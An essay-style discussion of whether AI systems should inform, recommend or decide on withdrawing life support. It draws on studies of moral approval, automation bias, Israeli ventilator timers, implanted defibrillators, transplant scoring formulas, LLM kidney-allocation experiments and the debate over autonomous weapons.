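If the man's wife agrees to see a prediction, the hospital still has to choose what form it takes. It could be a figure (a 70% chance that he would refuse further treatment), advice to stop the ventilator, or an order that staff carry out unless somebody objects. The prediction would be equally accurate in all three forms, but each would leave her less to decide than the one before.

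### The case for each role

A machine that only informs leaves people to weigh the decision themselves. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, a woman who had long made decisions for her husband compared a predictor to a road map, which would give her somewhere to start without deciding for her. But people can ignore information. Doctors in the SUPPORT trial received forecasts and reports of their patients' wishes, and went on treating them much as before. A number alone also does little to help a relative who cannot bear to decide.

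A recommendation offers her more relief, because she can simply accept it. But it contains a judgement that the figure does not. Let w again be how many times worse it is to die against one's wishes than to be treated against them. If p is the chance that he would refuse treatment, stopping does less harm on average only when:

p > w / (1 + w)

If wrongly stopping life support and wrongly continuing it are equally bad, a system should recommend stopping when the predicted chance that the patient will not recover is above 50%. If wrongly stopping is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. Given the same 70% prediction, a system built on the first view would recommend stopping and one built on the second would recommend continuing. A family that sees only the recommendation cannot tell that the developers made this value judgment, or what it was.

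A machine that decides could act at once, treat like cases alike and never tire. Hubbard and Greenblum would eventually give an algorithm this role for patients who left enough data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* covers five writers on the subject. All five, including Moor, agree that people cannot responsibly hand over all responsibility to computers. One of them, John Ladd, thought computers were better suited to controlling work that demands fast, accurate processing for long periods, and people were better suited to control where surprises are likely. Another, Arthur Kuflik, distinguished between overriding a computer in a particular case and reviewing its performance from time to time.

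The decision to withdraw life support is seldom urgent, since doctors can usually keep the patient alive while they think. If a machine made the decision, periodic review would come too late for any patient who had died because of its mistake. Someone would therefore have to be able to step in before each withdrawal, and that system would not be very different from one in which the machine recommends.

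### How people judge a machine that ends treatment

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Most used a story set in 2051 about a man who has been in a coma for five years after an accident and will probably never regain consciousness. Either a human doctor or a machine turns off his ventilator or keeps it on. In some versions, one doctor or machine recommends and another decides. Participants rated their moral approval of the decision from 1 to 7.

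| Situation | People in the experiment | How much more they approved of humans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor or machine withdraws support | 628 English speakers | 0.76 |
| One doctor or machine withdraws support | 301 Czech speakers | 0.52 |
| Two humans or two machines withdraw support | 285 Finnish speakers | 0.81 |
| Two humans or two machines withdraw support | 401 English speakers | 1.04 |
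| Two humans or two machines withdraw support | 1,154 English speakers | 0.63 |
| Two humans or two machines continue support | The same 1,154 | 0.00 |

The published differences imply that approval was lower even when an AI only recommended withdrawing life support and a human doctor adopted the recommendation. Approval was about 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale than when both were human in the Finnish sample, and about 0.5 points lower in the smaller English-speaking sample with paired decision-makers. These differences are modest, and the Finnish one could be chance, but they suggest that a hospital would not recover all the lost approval by having a doctor sign the order.

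Another experiment, with 830 people, described a conscious, terminally ill patient who felt he was suffocating and repeatedly asked for an end to it. When the doctor or machine removed his respirator, participants preferred the human by only 0.29 points, which was not statistically significant, though the true gap could be as large as 0.70 points. In the other three versions, including the one in which the patient received a lethal drug, participants clearly preferred the human. These results do not support the conclusion, in both the paper's abstract and the University of Turku's press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans* (2025), that the difference disappears when the patient asks to die, even by lethal injection. A patient's request may well make people more willing to accept a machine's part in his death, but this experiment leaves the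 question open.

Competence explains some of the gap. Laakasuo and colleagues told 1,089 people that the doctor or machine was either very precise and praised by colleagues, or constantly made mistakes. When both were described as highly competent, people approved of withdrawal by the machine almost as much as by the human (a difference of 0.15 points, again not significant). However, they preferred the human by 0.47 points when the decision was to continue support, a difference that earlier experiments had not found.

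Explanations mattered less. In the last experiment, 1,097 people read about a machine that withdrew support using either an explainable method, such as a linear regression, or an unexplainable one, such as a neural network. Being explainable raised approval by 0.21 points, about as much as 12 extra percentage points of accuracy. The experiment had no human doctor for comparison, so it cannot show how much an explanation would narrow the gap in approval between machines and doctors. The explanation also concerned how the algorithm worked, while the man's wife would presumably care more about what in her husband's life suggested he would have refused life support.

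The coma stories left out the patient's wishes. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that future versions could add a do-not-resuscitate statement or the family's consent to the use of AI. The experiments are about machines that judge whether treatment should end, and people may feel differently about a machine that estimates what the patient wanted.

### Surgery, missiles and advice

Bigman and Gray (2018) had earlier found the same reluctance in decisions meant to save lives. Their paper, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, described a child who would probably be paralysed without an operation that had a 5% chance of killing him. His parents could not be reached, so a doctor or a computer decided to operate. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for the doctor or computer to make the decision.

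| Decision and outcome | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operation, child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike, misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The computer that saved the child was rated slightly lower than the doctor whose patient died, although the ratings come from separate experiments. Participants thought machines were less able to think than people and almost unable to feel, and in most of the experiments these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the difference. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable.

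Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people who should decide about the operation. Sixty-four chose the doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone. This result is hard to compare with Laakasuo's, which looks less favourable to advice, because the two studies asked different questions. Bigman and Gray's participants saw all the options side by side, so they may have seen the computer's advice as an addition to the doctor's judgement. In Laakasuo's experiments each person saw only one combination of recommender and decision-maker, and the advice was to let someone die.

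### What approval can show about what is right

People seem more accepting of preference predictors than of machines that end treatment. In the survey that Refolo and colleagues describe, most people wanted a predictor to help their surrogates, and most experienced surrogates also liked the idea. But *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that surrogates and patients disagree about whose preferences should determine how the decision is made. Surrogates thought they should choose the method, including whether to use a predictor.

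More surveys would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about who is entitled to choose. But attitudes still matter. A hospital has a practical reason to take a family's distrust of the machine seriously, because the family may contest a decision it would otherwise have accepted. And if the man himself would have hated to have a computer involved, that counts against using one, for much the same reason that his opinion of ventilators counts.

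A stranger's rating of an invented case has neither kind of weight. It may reflect something true, such as that a machine cannot be held accountable to the son, or it may reflect unfamiliarity. It helps to know why people object. Researchers can test whether a machine is less competent, but accuracy figures cannot settle the objection that it doesn't feel, because that depends on whether a good decision requires feeling, which people have to argue about.

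People can disapprove of a machine without thinking that it chose wrongly. In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80% of the participants who were willing to judge machines morally said that the decision-maker, whether a human pilot, an AI or a drone, should launch a missile at a terrorist compound despite the risk to a child. These participants still blamed humans and machines differently for their actions.

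### How advice turns into a decision

A doctor who is free to refuse a machine's recommendation may never seriously consider refusing it. The engineer Mary Cummings discusses the evidence on automation bias in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task, with help from an automated aid. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect advice from the aid, although they could have checked it against other information that contradicted it. The task was artificial and no lives were at stake, so the figure does not apply directly to doctors, but staff in a busy intensive care unit also have to do several things at once.

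Cummings adds a second danger, which she calls a moral buffer, the psychological distance that a computer puts between people and the consequences of what they do. One of her examples is APACHE, which its designers recommended only for consultation. She imagines overworked staff who have seen it prove right many times and start to treat its output as the default. They could then tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support.

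Automation bias and the moral buffer are different problems. A doctor might check a prediction thoroughly and still feel that the computer made the decision, or feel fully responsible and never check. Cummings's evidence for the moral buffer is mostly indirect. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people believed they were giving someone electric shocks. When they could see the person, 70% refused, compared with 35% when he was out of sight and out of contact. The buffer therefore seems a greater risk for an official or a consultant who knows the patient mainly from a screen than for a wife at his bedside.

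Danaher would welcome some of this distance because it spares people guilt over choices with no good answer. He may be right about a relative who has already thought hard about what the patient wanted, but the distance is much less welcome in a doctor who has not yet looked at the evidence.

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn had raised the problem in a 1992 paper, which Weckert (2007) reprinted in *Computer Ethics*. They contrasted closed-loop systems, which act on their own decisions without human oversight, with open-loop systems, which recommend actions that a person may refuse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their view, people easily come to believe that they have handed responsibility to the computer, especially if the system is closed-loop or has a reputation as an expert. Friedman and Kahn therefore preferred open-loop systems. Cummings argues of APACHE that an open-loop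 system can become closed in practice if it has a reputation for being right, even if its software stays the same.

Hospitals could check whether a predictor is effectively making the decision by counting how often relatives disagree with it before and after they see its prediction. Suppose a hospital finds 42 disagreements in 100 cases before relatives see the prediction and only two afterwards. The predictor is then making nearly all the contested decisions, even if hospital policy says it only informs or recommends.

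### Overriding better advice

Too little trust also harms patients. In another of Bigman and Gray's experiments, people chose whether the doctor or the computer should decide about the child's operation. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer. The other 28% chose the doctor, who would be expected to fail five times as often. When people rated only one decision-maker, even a stated success rate of 95% did not significantly change how acceptable they found it.

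The same could happen with predictions of a patient's wishes. Suppose the man's wife is right about what he would want 70% of the time and a predictor is right 85% of the time. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she is still right only 70% of the time, so the predictor has not helped. If she always follows it, she is right 85% of the time but no longer makes the decision herself. She could do better than 85% if she overruled it only when she had relevant information it lacked, such as a conversation last month that left no written record. People often overrule a prediction because they dislike it, which is a poor reason. But if the predictor errs mostly by wrongly predicting that he would refuse treatment, she should be more hesitant to follow it when it favours withdrawal than when it favours treatment.

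### Designs that keep people deciding

*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that no hospital had successfully put a preference predictor into practice, and attributes this to the predictors' design. It argues that developers have treated them as technical copies of advance directives, with a few general preferences meant to apply everywhere, and have ignored the setting, timing and relationships involved. If so, when and how a family sees a prediction matters a great deal.

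The relatives should state their own view before they see the machine's prediction, and somebody should record it with their reasons. Sim and colleagues did this in Singapore. People still changed their minds, but the system's influence was visible. Friedman and Kahn describe the opposite approach in a program for teaching programming, which interrupted students when it detected an error and forced them back to its own solution, even if theirs would have worked. Friedman and Kahn feared that such programs weaken students' sense of responsibility for their own learning. A prediction could similarly weaken a wife's sense of responsibility for the decision if she sees it before she has thought about her husband's wishes.

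Friedman and Kahn also held that a computer should not imitate human intentions. A language model trained on the man's emails could easily write "I would not want to live like this" in his style. His wife might find that very hard to overrule, even though he never said it. The display should instead show a probability, the dated passages behind it, and how often such predictions have been wrong. Laakasuo's results suggest that giving reasons would make the machine slightly more acceptable, but do not show that reasons help people catch its errors. A fluent but mistaken explanation could make errors harder to catch.

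The best evidence in Cummings's paper supports making people justify what they do. In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These participants missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to report, followed less of its bad advice and performed better overall. A hospital could similarly require the consultant to write down why the evidence supports withdrawal, without citing the prediction as the only reason.

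Disagreement should lead to more time and to a review by somebody outside the treating team. More time matters because doctors often withdraw treatment before some patients would have woken. Review is less straightforward because, as Cummings notes, people feel less responsible for a task they share. She recommends involving as few people as possible in the decision, while the American societies want a committee of three to five for patients who have nobody to speak for them. A hospital can get some of the benefit of both if reviewers advise and one named person decides. That person must be free to refuse the machine's advice. Cass, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that an expert is less responsible for following a system's advice when an employer's policy demands it.

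A surrogate's silence should never lead to withdrawal. Wendler's proposal, in which the team plans to follow the prediction unless the surrogate has reason to think otherwise, works well enough when the prediction favours treatment. When it favours withdrawal, a man would lose life support if his wife was too distressed or intimidated to object. Treatment should continue until someone with authority actively decides to stop it. But a default with no end date could keep a man on a ventilator for months against his wishes, so it should run for a fixed period, after which somebody has to make the decision again.

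A hospital can also limit when a prediction appears. The survey *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* asked German anaesthetists and internists to imagine a program for cases with no valid advance directive and largely unknown preferences. That limit is sensible, because a prediction shown beside a clear and applicable refusal could only cast doubt on a decision the patient had already made.

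### The man of 61 and a 70% prediction

Suppose that on the fifth day the man's outlook is still uncertain, because he has a high enolase level but none of the other five signs. Before anyone runs the model, the consultant talks to the man's wife and son separately. The wife is fairly sure that he would refuse to stay on life support. She remembers how he talked about an uncle who spent his last years unable to feed himself. The son remembers his father saying that he would put up with anything to see his grandchildren grow up. A nurse writes down both views and how sure each person is.

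The wife agrees to see a prediction, and the model gives a 70% chance that her husband would refuse further treatment. The consultant explains that, if the model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 men with this result would want to continue. He shows her and the son the passages the figure is based on. He also checks what the model was predicting, because a 70% chance that the man would refuse months on a ventilator is weak evidence of whether he would refuse three more days of tests.

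The wife's view agrees with the model's result. If she is right 70% of the time about such questions, whichever answer is correct, and her errors are unrelated to the model's, her agreement raises the chance that he would refuse from 70% to 84%. If the son is just as reliable and his errors are also unrelated, his disagreement brings it back to 70%. But if the most important passage is an email about the same uncle, the wife's view and the model's result rest on the same evidence, which should count only once.

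At 84%, stopping does less harm on average unless a wrongful death is more than about 5.4 times as bad as unwanted treatment. At 70%, the limit is about 2.3 times. The consultant can ask the family which mistake the man would have minded more, without needing them to settle on a number. Even 70% might be enough if he dreaded dependence more than death, but not if he would have wanted every reasonable chance.

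Because the family disagrees and the outlook is uncertain, the consultant proposes a trial of three more days of full treatment and asks a colleague from another unit to review the case. If a scan on the seventh day shows widespread brain damage, the man has two of the six signs and a poor outcome is likely. The 70% then no longer applies, because the model calculated it for a different outlook. The consultant explains the new result, asks the wife and son again what the man would have wanted, and reruns the model only if the wife thinks it would help.

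In Utah the wife can now decide to have the ventilator stopped. In England the consultant decides, but the hospital should go to court first if the son still objects. If the scan had shown little damage and the man had begun to respond, treatment would have continued, with a new date set to review it. The same would have happened if the tests had been inconclusive, though his wife could still have concluded that he would not have wanted treatment to continue.

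Whoever decides to withdraw life support signs a short statement of the reasons. It includes what the man said about his uncle, the two signs of a poor outcome, the son's objection and why it did not prevail. The record also includes the prediction and the views the wife and son gave before they saw it, so the hospital can later check how often its predictor changes people's minds. If the son asks why his father died, the person who signed the statement should be able to explain without mentioning the 70%.

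## Comparing the choice with decisions medicine already gives to devices and formulas

So far a person has made and signed the decision about the man's ventilator. Medicine already leaves some other decisions to devices and formulas. An implanted defibrillator tries to restart a heart without waiting for anyone's approval, and a formula ranks the patients who need a new liver. Israel came closest to delegating the withdrawal of life support itself when its parliament allowed for a ventilator that switches itself off.

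### Ventilator timers in Israel

*The Dying Patient Law, 2005* (State of Israel, 2005) covers patients whom a doctor expects to die within six months even with treatment. If such a patient doesn't want his life prolonged, doctors may withhold treatment. They may not stop a continuous treatment when stopping is liable to cause his death, even if he asks them to, but they may decline to renew a treatment that comes in cycles, such as dialysis.

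A ventilator normally runs without a break, so the ban covers it. But the law also counts a treatment as cyclical if someone planned in advance, using "appropriate technological means", to give it in cycles. The drafters had in mind a timer that staff would set to run the ventilator for a fixed period while doctors and family talked. The ventilator would then stop by itself unless they wanted treatment to continue and someone reset the timer. Although the patient dies either way, the law treats switching off an ordinary ventilator as a forbidden withdrawal and deciding not to start another timed cycle as withholding.

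*Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction* (Barilan, 2015) traces the idea to 1978, when the manager of a religious Jewish hospital proposed it to the hospital's rabbi. Observant Jews already used timers to control electrical appliances on the Sabbath, when their law forbids switching them on or off. The rabbi approved, but nobody built the device.

Ravitsky (2005), in *Timers on ventilators*, gave the fullest defence of the plan while it was still a bill. She had sat on the public committee that drafted it. Jewish religious law, she wrote, compares a dying person to a flickering candle that nobody may touch. On this view, disconnection is wrong because it is a human act that ends a life, even when death would be an acceptable outcome. Ravitsky compared this to convicting a guilty man on tainted evidence, where the verdict may be right but the court has reached it by a forbidden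 route. She rejected the charge that a timer replaces ethics with trickery, because it offers a permitted route to an outcome that the tradition can already accept.

Her defence works for people who think the wrong lies in the act of disconnecting. It works less well for people who think it is wrong to aim at a patient's death, because doctors who let a timer run out may have the same aim as doctors who switch off life support. People who see no moral difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment may think the timer solves a problem the law created.

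Ravitsky's practical argument is stronger. If nobody may stop a ventilator, patients may refuse one that could have saved them, for fear of never getting off it. Barilan likewise argues that bans on disconnection in general can shorten the lives they are meant to protect. The ban also keeps people on ventilators who never had the chance to refuse. For *Making Decisions About Artificial Ventilation at the End of Life*, Gilbar and Karako-Eyal (2017) interviewed 22 doctors in four Israeli hospitals. In an emergency, with only minutes to act and no documents available, the doctors usually connected the patient. One had ventilated an old woman and then learned from her angry family that she had refused this in writing. A timer would have provided a way to end her ventilation.

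The timer would also have added a risk for everyone else. Barilan points out that manufacturers design ventilators so that almost nothing can stop them by accident, whereas a timer makes each patient's life depend on somebody remembering to reset it. If staff missed one reset in 10,000, a hospital that ventilated 1,000 patients for ten days each, with daily resets, would expect one accidental stoppage. An alarm would prevent most such stoppages. As another safeguard, Barilan suggests starting everybody on an ordinary ventilator and moving only those who ask to a timed one, but patients in a coma cannot ask.

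Barilan also noticed that hospitals already had a ventilator that works in cycles. When staff move a patient between rooms, they often use a portable machine driven by the pressure in an oxygen tank that somebody has to keep changing. Declining to change the tank would be the kind of omission the law requires. The drafting committee never discussed this. Barilan guesses that people think of the portable machine as a life-saver and could not picture it as a way to let a patient die. If he is right, the line between acting and refraining depends partly on how people see a machine, not only on what they do.

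For the family of the 61-year-old man, the most serious problem is that a timer reverses the default. If his wife and son are still arguing when the period ends, a timed ventilator will let him die, whereas an ordinary one would keep him alive. A hospital should therefore let a timer run out only after someone with authority has recorded a decision to stop. Ravitsky assumes a discussion of this kind. The timer is then not used to assess the man's outlook or wishes. It carries out one step of a decision that people have made, and mainly spares a doctor from having to do so.

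### Whether the timers were ever used

Timers seem never to have become part of ordinary care. In 2012 Hadassah Medical Organization in Jerusalem registered a trial, *Safety of the Automatic Respiration Transfer System- Timer* (2012), with 20 patients and a planned start in January 2013. The registry lists its status as unknown. Siegel-Itzkovich reported in *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested* that at about that time the health ministry set aside money for ten timers, at 50,000 shekels each. This design would run for 24 hours and give a warning after 12. The doctor leading the tests said that technical problems had plagued it and he could not predict when it would be ready. In March 2015 Barilan reported that Hadassah's ethics board had approved a pilot study only a few weeks earlier. No results appear to have followed.

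Doctors and courts used other methods. Some of the doctors whom Gilbar and Karako-Eyal interviewed stopped adding treatments such as antibiotics. One described following the steps for weaning a patient off a ventilator, though she knew the patient would probably not be able to breathe without it. These doctors were trying to respect their patients' wishes, but when doctors have to disguise a decision, it is hard for families to question it or hospitals to review it.

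In 2014 a Tel Aviv court let doctors gradually reduce the ventilator support of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that paralyses the muscles. The attorney general had proposed this as a lawful alternative to disconnection. *Advance Directives in Israel* (2023) argues that the ruling undermined the law because the man was not expected to die within six months and the treatment was continuous. The decision does not bind later judges, but another court followed the same course in 2025 for Michael Podolsky, a 44-year-old with ALS who could communicate only with his eyes. Ynet's *ALS patient undergoes court-approved euthanasia at Sheba hospital* reports that the judge ordered the doctor to ask Podolsky again, immediately before starting, whether he was still sure, which a timer could not do.

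The Israeli law would be hard to apply to the 61-year-old man. A person in a coma can live for years on a ventilator, so doctors might not be able to classify him as dying. If they could, his wife's statement that he would not want to go on would count as evidence, but the law would also require him to be suffering significantly. Once the son took the dispute to a hospital committee, the doctor would have to keep the man alive until the committee ruled, if possible with treatment that is not continuous, for which a working timer would have been useful.

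### The defibrillator that does not ask

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It acts within seconds, often before anyone knows that something is wrong, so it makes the decision to shock rather than only informing or advising someone.

The philosopher Jason Millar calls the device a moral proxy, meaning that it answers, on the patient's behalf, the moral question of whether to attempt resuscitation. He separates this decision from the resuscitation attempt, which the patient also hands over to the device. The decision needs only a setting: on always means yes, and off means no, which respects a do-not-resuscitate order. The attempt needs leads, a battery and an algorithm that recognises the rhythm. Without claiming that the device has a mind, Millar thinks it is enough for engineers to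 treat it as if it were a proxy, because they will then notice that a setting can respect or override what a patient wants.

A setting that someone else chose without asking the patient would be a form of paternalism, the old practice in which doctors decided what was best and told the patient afterwards. Informed consent has to be ongoing, so the patient must also be able to change the setting. Millar also suggests that a well-designed device might come closer than a human to the ideal proxy, who makes no decisions and only passes on the patient's wishes, because relatives can let bias or emotion get in the way.

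That last suggestion gives only limited support to preference predictors. A defibrillator passes on a wish that the patient has already expressed by agreeing to the implant and its setting, whereas a predictor has to infer what the patient would have wanted. If the man of 61 had signed a clear refusal of long-term ventilation, a machine that reliably brought it to the consultant's attention would be a proxy in Millar's sense. A model that puts the chance of refusal at 70% is not a proxy in that sense, because it is guessing at his wishes.

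A device that faithfully carries out a patient's choice may be acting on an outdated one. A patient may accept a defibrillator at 60, develop incurable cancer at 70, and receive painful shocks while dying because nobody thought to reprogram it. American heart specialists have agreed since 2010 that a patient with capacity may have the shocks switched off, that a surrogate may request this for a patient without capacity, and that a clinician who objects should find a colleague who will do it. Switching the device off leaves the heart beating, but the device will no longer intervene if a dangerous rhythm occurs.

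If the 61-year-old man had been fitted with a defibrillator, it might have restarted his heart before his wife could speak, and few people would say it had taken a decision away from her. There would have been no time to consult her, he would have accepted the device in advance, and if he survived and could still make his own decisions, he could have it switched off. None of these three conditions holds for a machine that stops his ventilator on the fifth day.

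### Formulas that choose between patients

Transplant services let formulas do more than inform. Since 2002, American hospitals have ranked most adults waiting for a liver largely by a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which estimates the risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The original version used three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

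Bilirubin rises when the liver fails to clear waste, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 23. If his creatinine doubles to 3, he scores 30 and moves up the list. Blood group and distance also affect who gets an offer, and the surgeon or the patient can still turn an offer down.

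A public rule suits the choice of who receives a donated liver because several patients have a claim to the same organ. Each family would favour its own relative, so no family can judge fairly between them, and a doctor treating one of the patients is not neutral either. Officials can settle the rule before they know whom it will favour, publish it, apply it to everybody, and correct it when they find errors. The original MELD formula understated women's need because women tend to have less creatinine in their blood than men with equally damaged kidneys. That error would have been harder to find in surgeons' private judgements, and since 2023 the American formula has taken sex into account.

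Pandemic planners have applied the same reasoning to ventilators. New York's 2015 guidelines would have had a triage officer or committee not involved in the patient's care make the choice, guided by an organ failure score. They would also have allowed moving a ventilator from one patient to another with a better chance of survival. The *Israeli Position Paper* on triage during the COVID-19 pandemic reports that its commission of experts was about evenly divided on whether to disconnect a patient with a slim chance of survival, and left the question open. The commission was willing to consider moving such patients out of intensive care and withholding further cycles of dialysis.

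Deciding whether a patient would want life support is different from deciding which patient should get it. Suppose that one man has a 60% chance of surviving on a ventilator and another has a 30% chance. If there is only one ventilator, giving it to the first man is more likely to save a life. If there are two, the only question about the second man is whether he would want to take a 30% chance. A rule that treats both men alike is fair when they compete for a ventilator, but when they don't, it ignores the main thing that may distinguish them, which is what each man wants. The Israeli law explicitly separates the two decisions by allowing only a dying patient's condition, wishes and suffering to govern his treatment, which excludes another patient's need.

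Hospitals should also keep the two choices separate in practice. If a hospital needs the 61-year-old man's bed, it should say so and apply a published rule, rather than let the shortage influence an estimate of what he would have wanted.

### Language models and kidneys

A formula such as MELD has few terms, and anyone can read them. A language model asked to rank patients would apply priorities that nobody had chosen. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with people who had faced the same invented choices. In one test, they chose which of two patients should receive the only kidney, based on each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People picked the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. Eight models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs.

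The researchers compared the models with 289 people who had judged every pairing of eight patient types, which varied by age, drinking and general health. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but diverged when considerations conflicted. People usually put youth ahead of light drinking, but they could prefer an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. When offered a coin toss, people used it fairly often and the models hardly ever did.

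Dickerson and colleagues regard this decisiveness as a fault because it hides reasonable disagreement. For allocation, that criticism is only partly right. A public rule ought to treat identical cases the same way, and a patient's place on a transplant list should not depend on who was on duty. But the models lacked a process by which the public could examine and reject a rule such as "the younger patient always wins". The scenarios also left out medical compatibility and the other factors in real allocation, and most of the models are now old.

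The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% accuracy. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, reached 77.6% on the same data. A transplant service has little reason to use a language model if rules that people can inspect predict their choices just as well.

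The results are also discouraging for personalised prediction. After training, some models chose the coin toss, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a definite choice. The models also missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had wanted to toss. Showing a model a few of one person's decisions also failed to recover that person's preferences. Choosing between strangers differs from choosing for oneself, so this is only indirect evidence about life support. But it suggests that a model may learn what a group tends to choose without learning when a particular member would hesitate.

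### Software that would certify capacity

Under a plan reported in January 2026, the Australian campaigner Philip Nitschke would use AI at an earlier point, to assess whether a person seeking assisted suicide has the capacity to make that decision. A doctor or psychiatrist usually makes this judgement. The person would still decide, but only if the software found them capable. The software would not have to predict the person's wishes, since the person can state them, but its two possible errors are very unequal. Someone it wrongly turns away can ask a human for a second assessment, while someone it wrongly approves during a treatable depression, or under pressure from relatives, may die. There is also no emergency that would justify leaving out the human assessor. Software might reasonably flag doubts for a professional to examine, but it should not be able to rule them out on its own.

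### Sorting the cases

These delegated decisions differ in who set the rule, whether the patient agreed to it, whether anyone can undo an error, and whether there is time for a person to decide. The last row describes a machine that would stop life support based on the patient's predicted preference.

| Case | Who set the rule | Did the patient agree? | Can anyone undo an error? | Is there time for a person to decide? |
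|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator timer | Parliament; doctors and family set each period | The law requires evidence of his wishes | Not after a wrongful stop | Yes, before the period ends |
| Defibrillator | Manufacturer and cardiologist | Normally, before the implant | He can have unwanted shocks switched off; a missed rhythm may kill him | No, only seconds |
| Transplant ranking | A public body | He joins the list under known rules | Sometimes, if another organ comes in time | Yes, when officials write the rule; little when an organ arrives |
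| Pandemic triage | Government or hospital | No | Rarely | Little |
| Capacity software | Its developer | He asks for the assessment | A wrongful refusal, yes; a wrongful approval, no | Yes |
| Withdrawal by predictor | Its developer | Rarely | Unwanted treatment can stop; a wrongful withdrawal is final | Usually days |

The case for letting a machine act alone is strongest for the defibrillator, because waiting for a person would defeat its purpose and the patient has normally agreed to it. In pandemic triage, patients have not given that agreement, and most mistakes cannot be remedied. Triage therefore has to be justified by scarcity and by a rule that officials made in public and apply to everyone, so a secret or improvised formula would be very hard to defend.

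Withdrawal by predictor has the weakest claim in the table, but two of its answers could change. A legislature or hospital could publish the threshold at which the machine acts, and a patient could agree to it while he still had capacity. The other two would stay the same. Doctors can usually keep the man alive for the days his wife and son need, and if the machine stopped his ventilator wrongly, nobody could restore his chance of recovery.

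## Comparing the choice with weapons that select targets, and settling who answers for errors

Governments have debated at the United Nations since 2014 whether to allow weapons that can kill people without a human decision. Much of the debate is about who can hold the authority to kill and who answers for mistakes. Giving a machine authority over the 61-year-old man's ventilator would raise both questions, but intensive care differs from war in ways that weaken some of the arguments from the weapons debate.

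### What makes a weapon autonomous

On 4 September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the parts need only operate together. A sensor in one place might find the target, software in another confirm it and a launcher in a third fire, and the next attack might use different parts.

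A hospital could assemble a similar system unintentionally. One program might forecast a poor outcome, another might predict that the patient would refuse treatment, and a third might draft the order to withdraw it. Together they may leave a person little to do except sign the order, even though no single program made the decision.

Many weapons in use are partly autonomous. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), AI takes control of many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine for the last 500 metres of their approach, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The machine completes an attack on a target that a person has chosen. The nearest equivalent in intensive care is a device that adjusts sedatives and ventilator settings after someone has decided to withdraw life support. However, nurses at the bedside can step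 in far more easily than a distant drone pilot.

### Authority that nobody can hand over

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody can legitimately delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process. He starts from the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Asaro thinks these rules need human interpretation. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. To apply those tests, a soldier has to understand what the person was doing and why.

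Asaro then separates whether a machine could make such decisions well from whether it should make them at all. He compares the machine to a program that replaces a judge. Defendants have a right to question the rules and how a court applies them, and to appeal to another person's understanding. No level of accuracy would make up for losing that right. In an army, commanders can pass authority to subordinates because subordinates can also bear responsibility, and commanders must still supervise them. A machine can't bear responsibility, so nobody can give it the authority. If a machine recognises civilians better than soldiers do, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers.

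The comparison with a court fits a hospital better than a battlefield, because the man's wife and son can question a decision about his ventilator before anyone acts on it. A person under attack has no such chance, whether a soldier or a machine decides.

### Dignity and the responsibility gap

Opponents of autonomous weapons also argue that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, raised this objection in 2013. On this view, the machine treats a person as data that match a target, and nobody considers him as a human being before he dies. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm a moral red line and "not something that you can fix with better technology".

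Conventional war seldom gives its victims this kind of consideration either. An artillery crew shelling a distant position knows nothing about the individuals there, and a soldier who can see his victim may hate him. Defenders of the argument can answer that somebody at least decided the attack was worth the deaths. That decision shows less respect than the word "dignity" suggests, but with a fully autonomous weapon, no person would make it.

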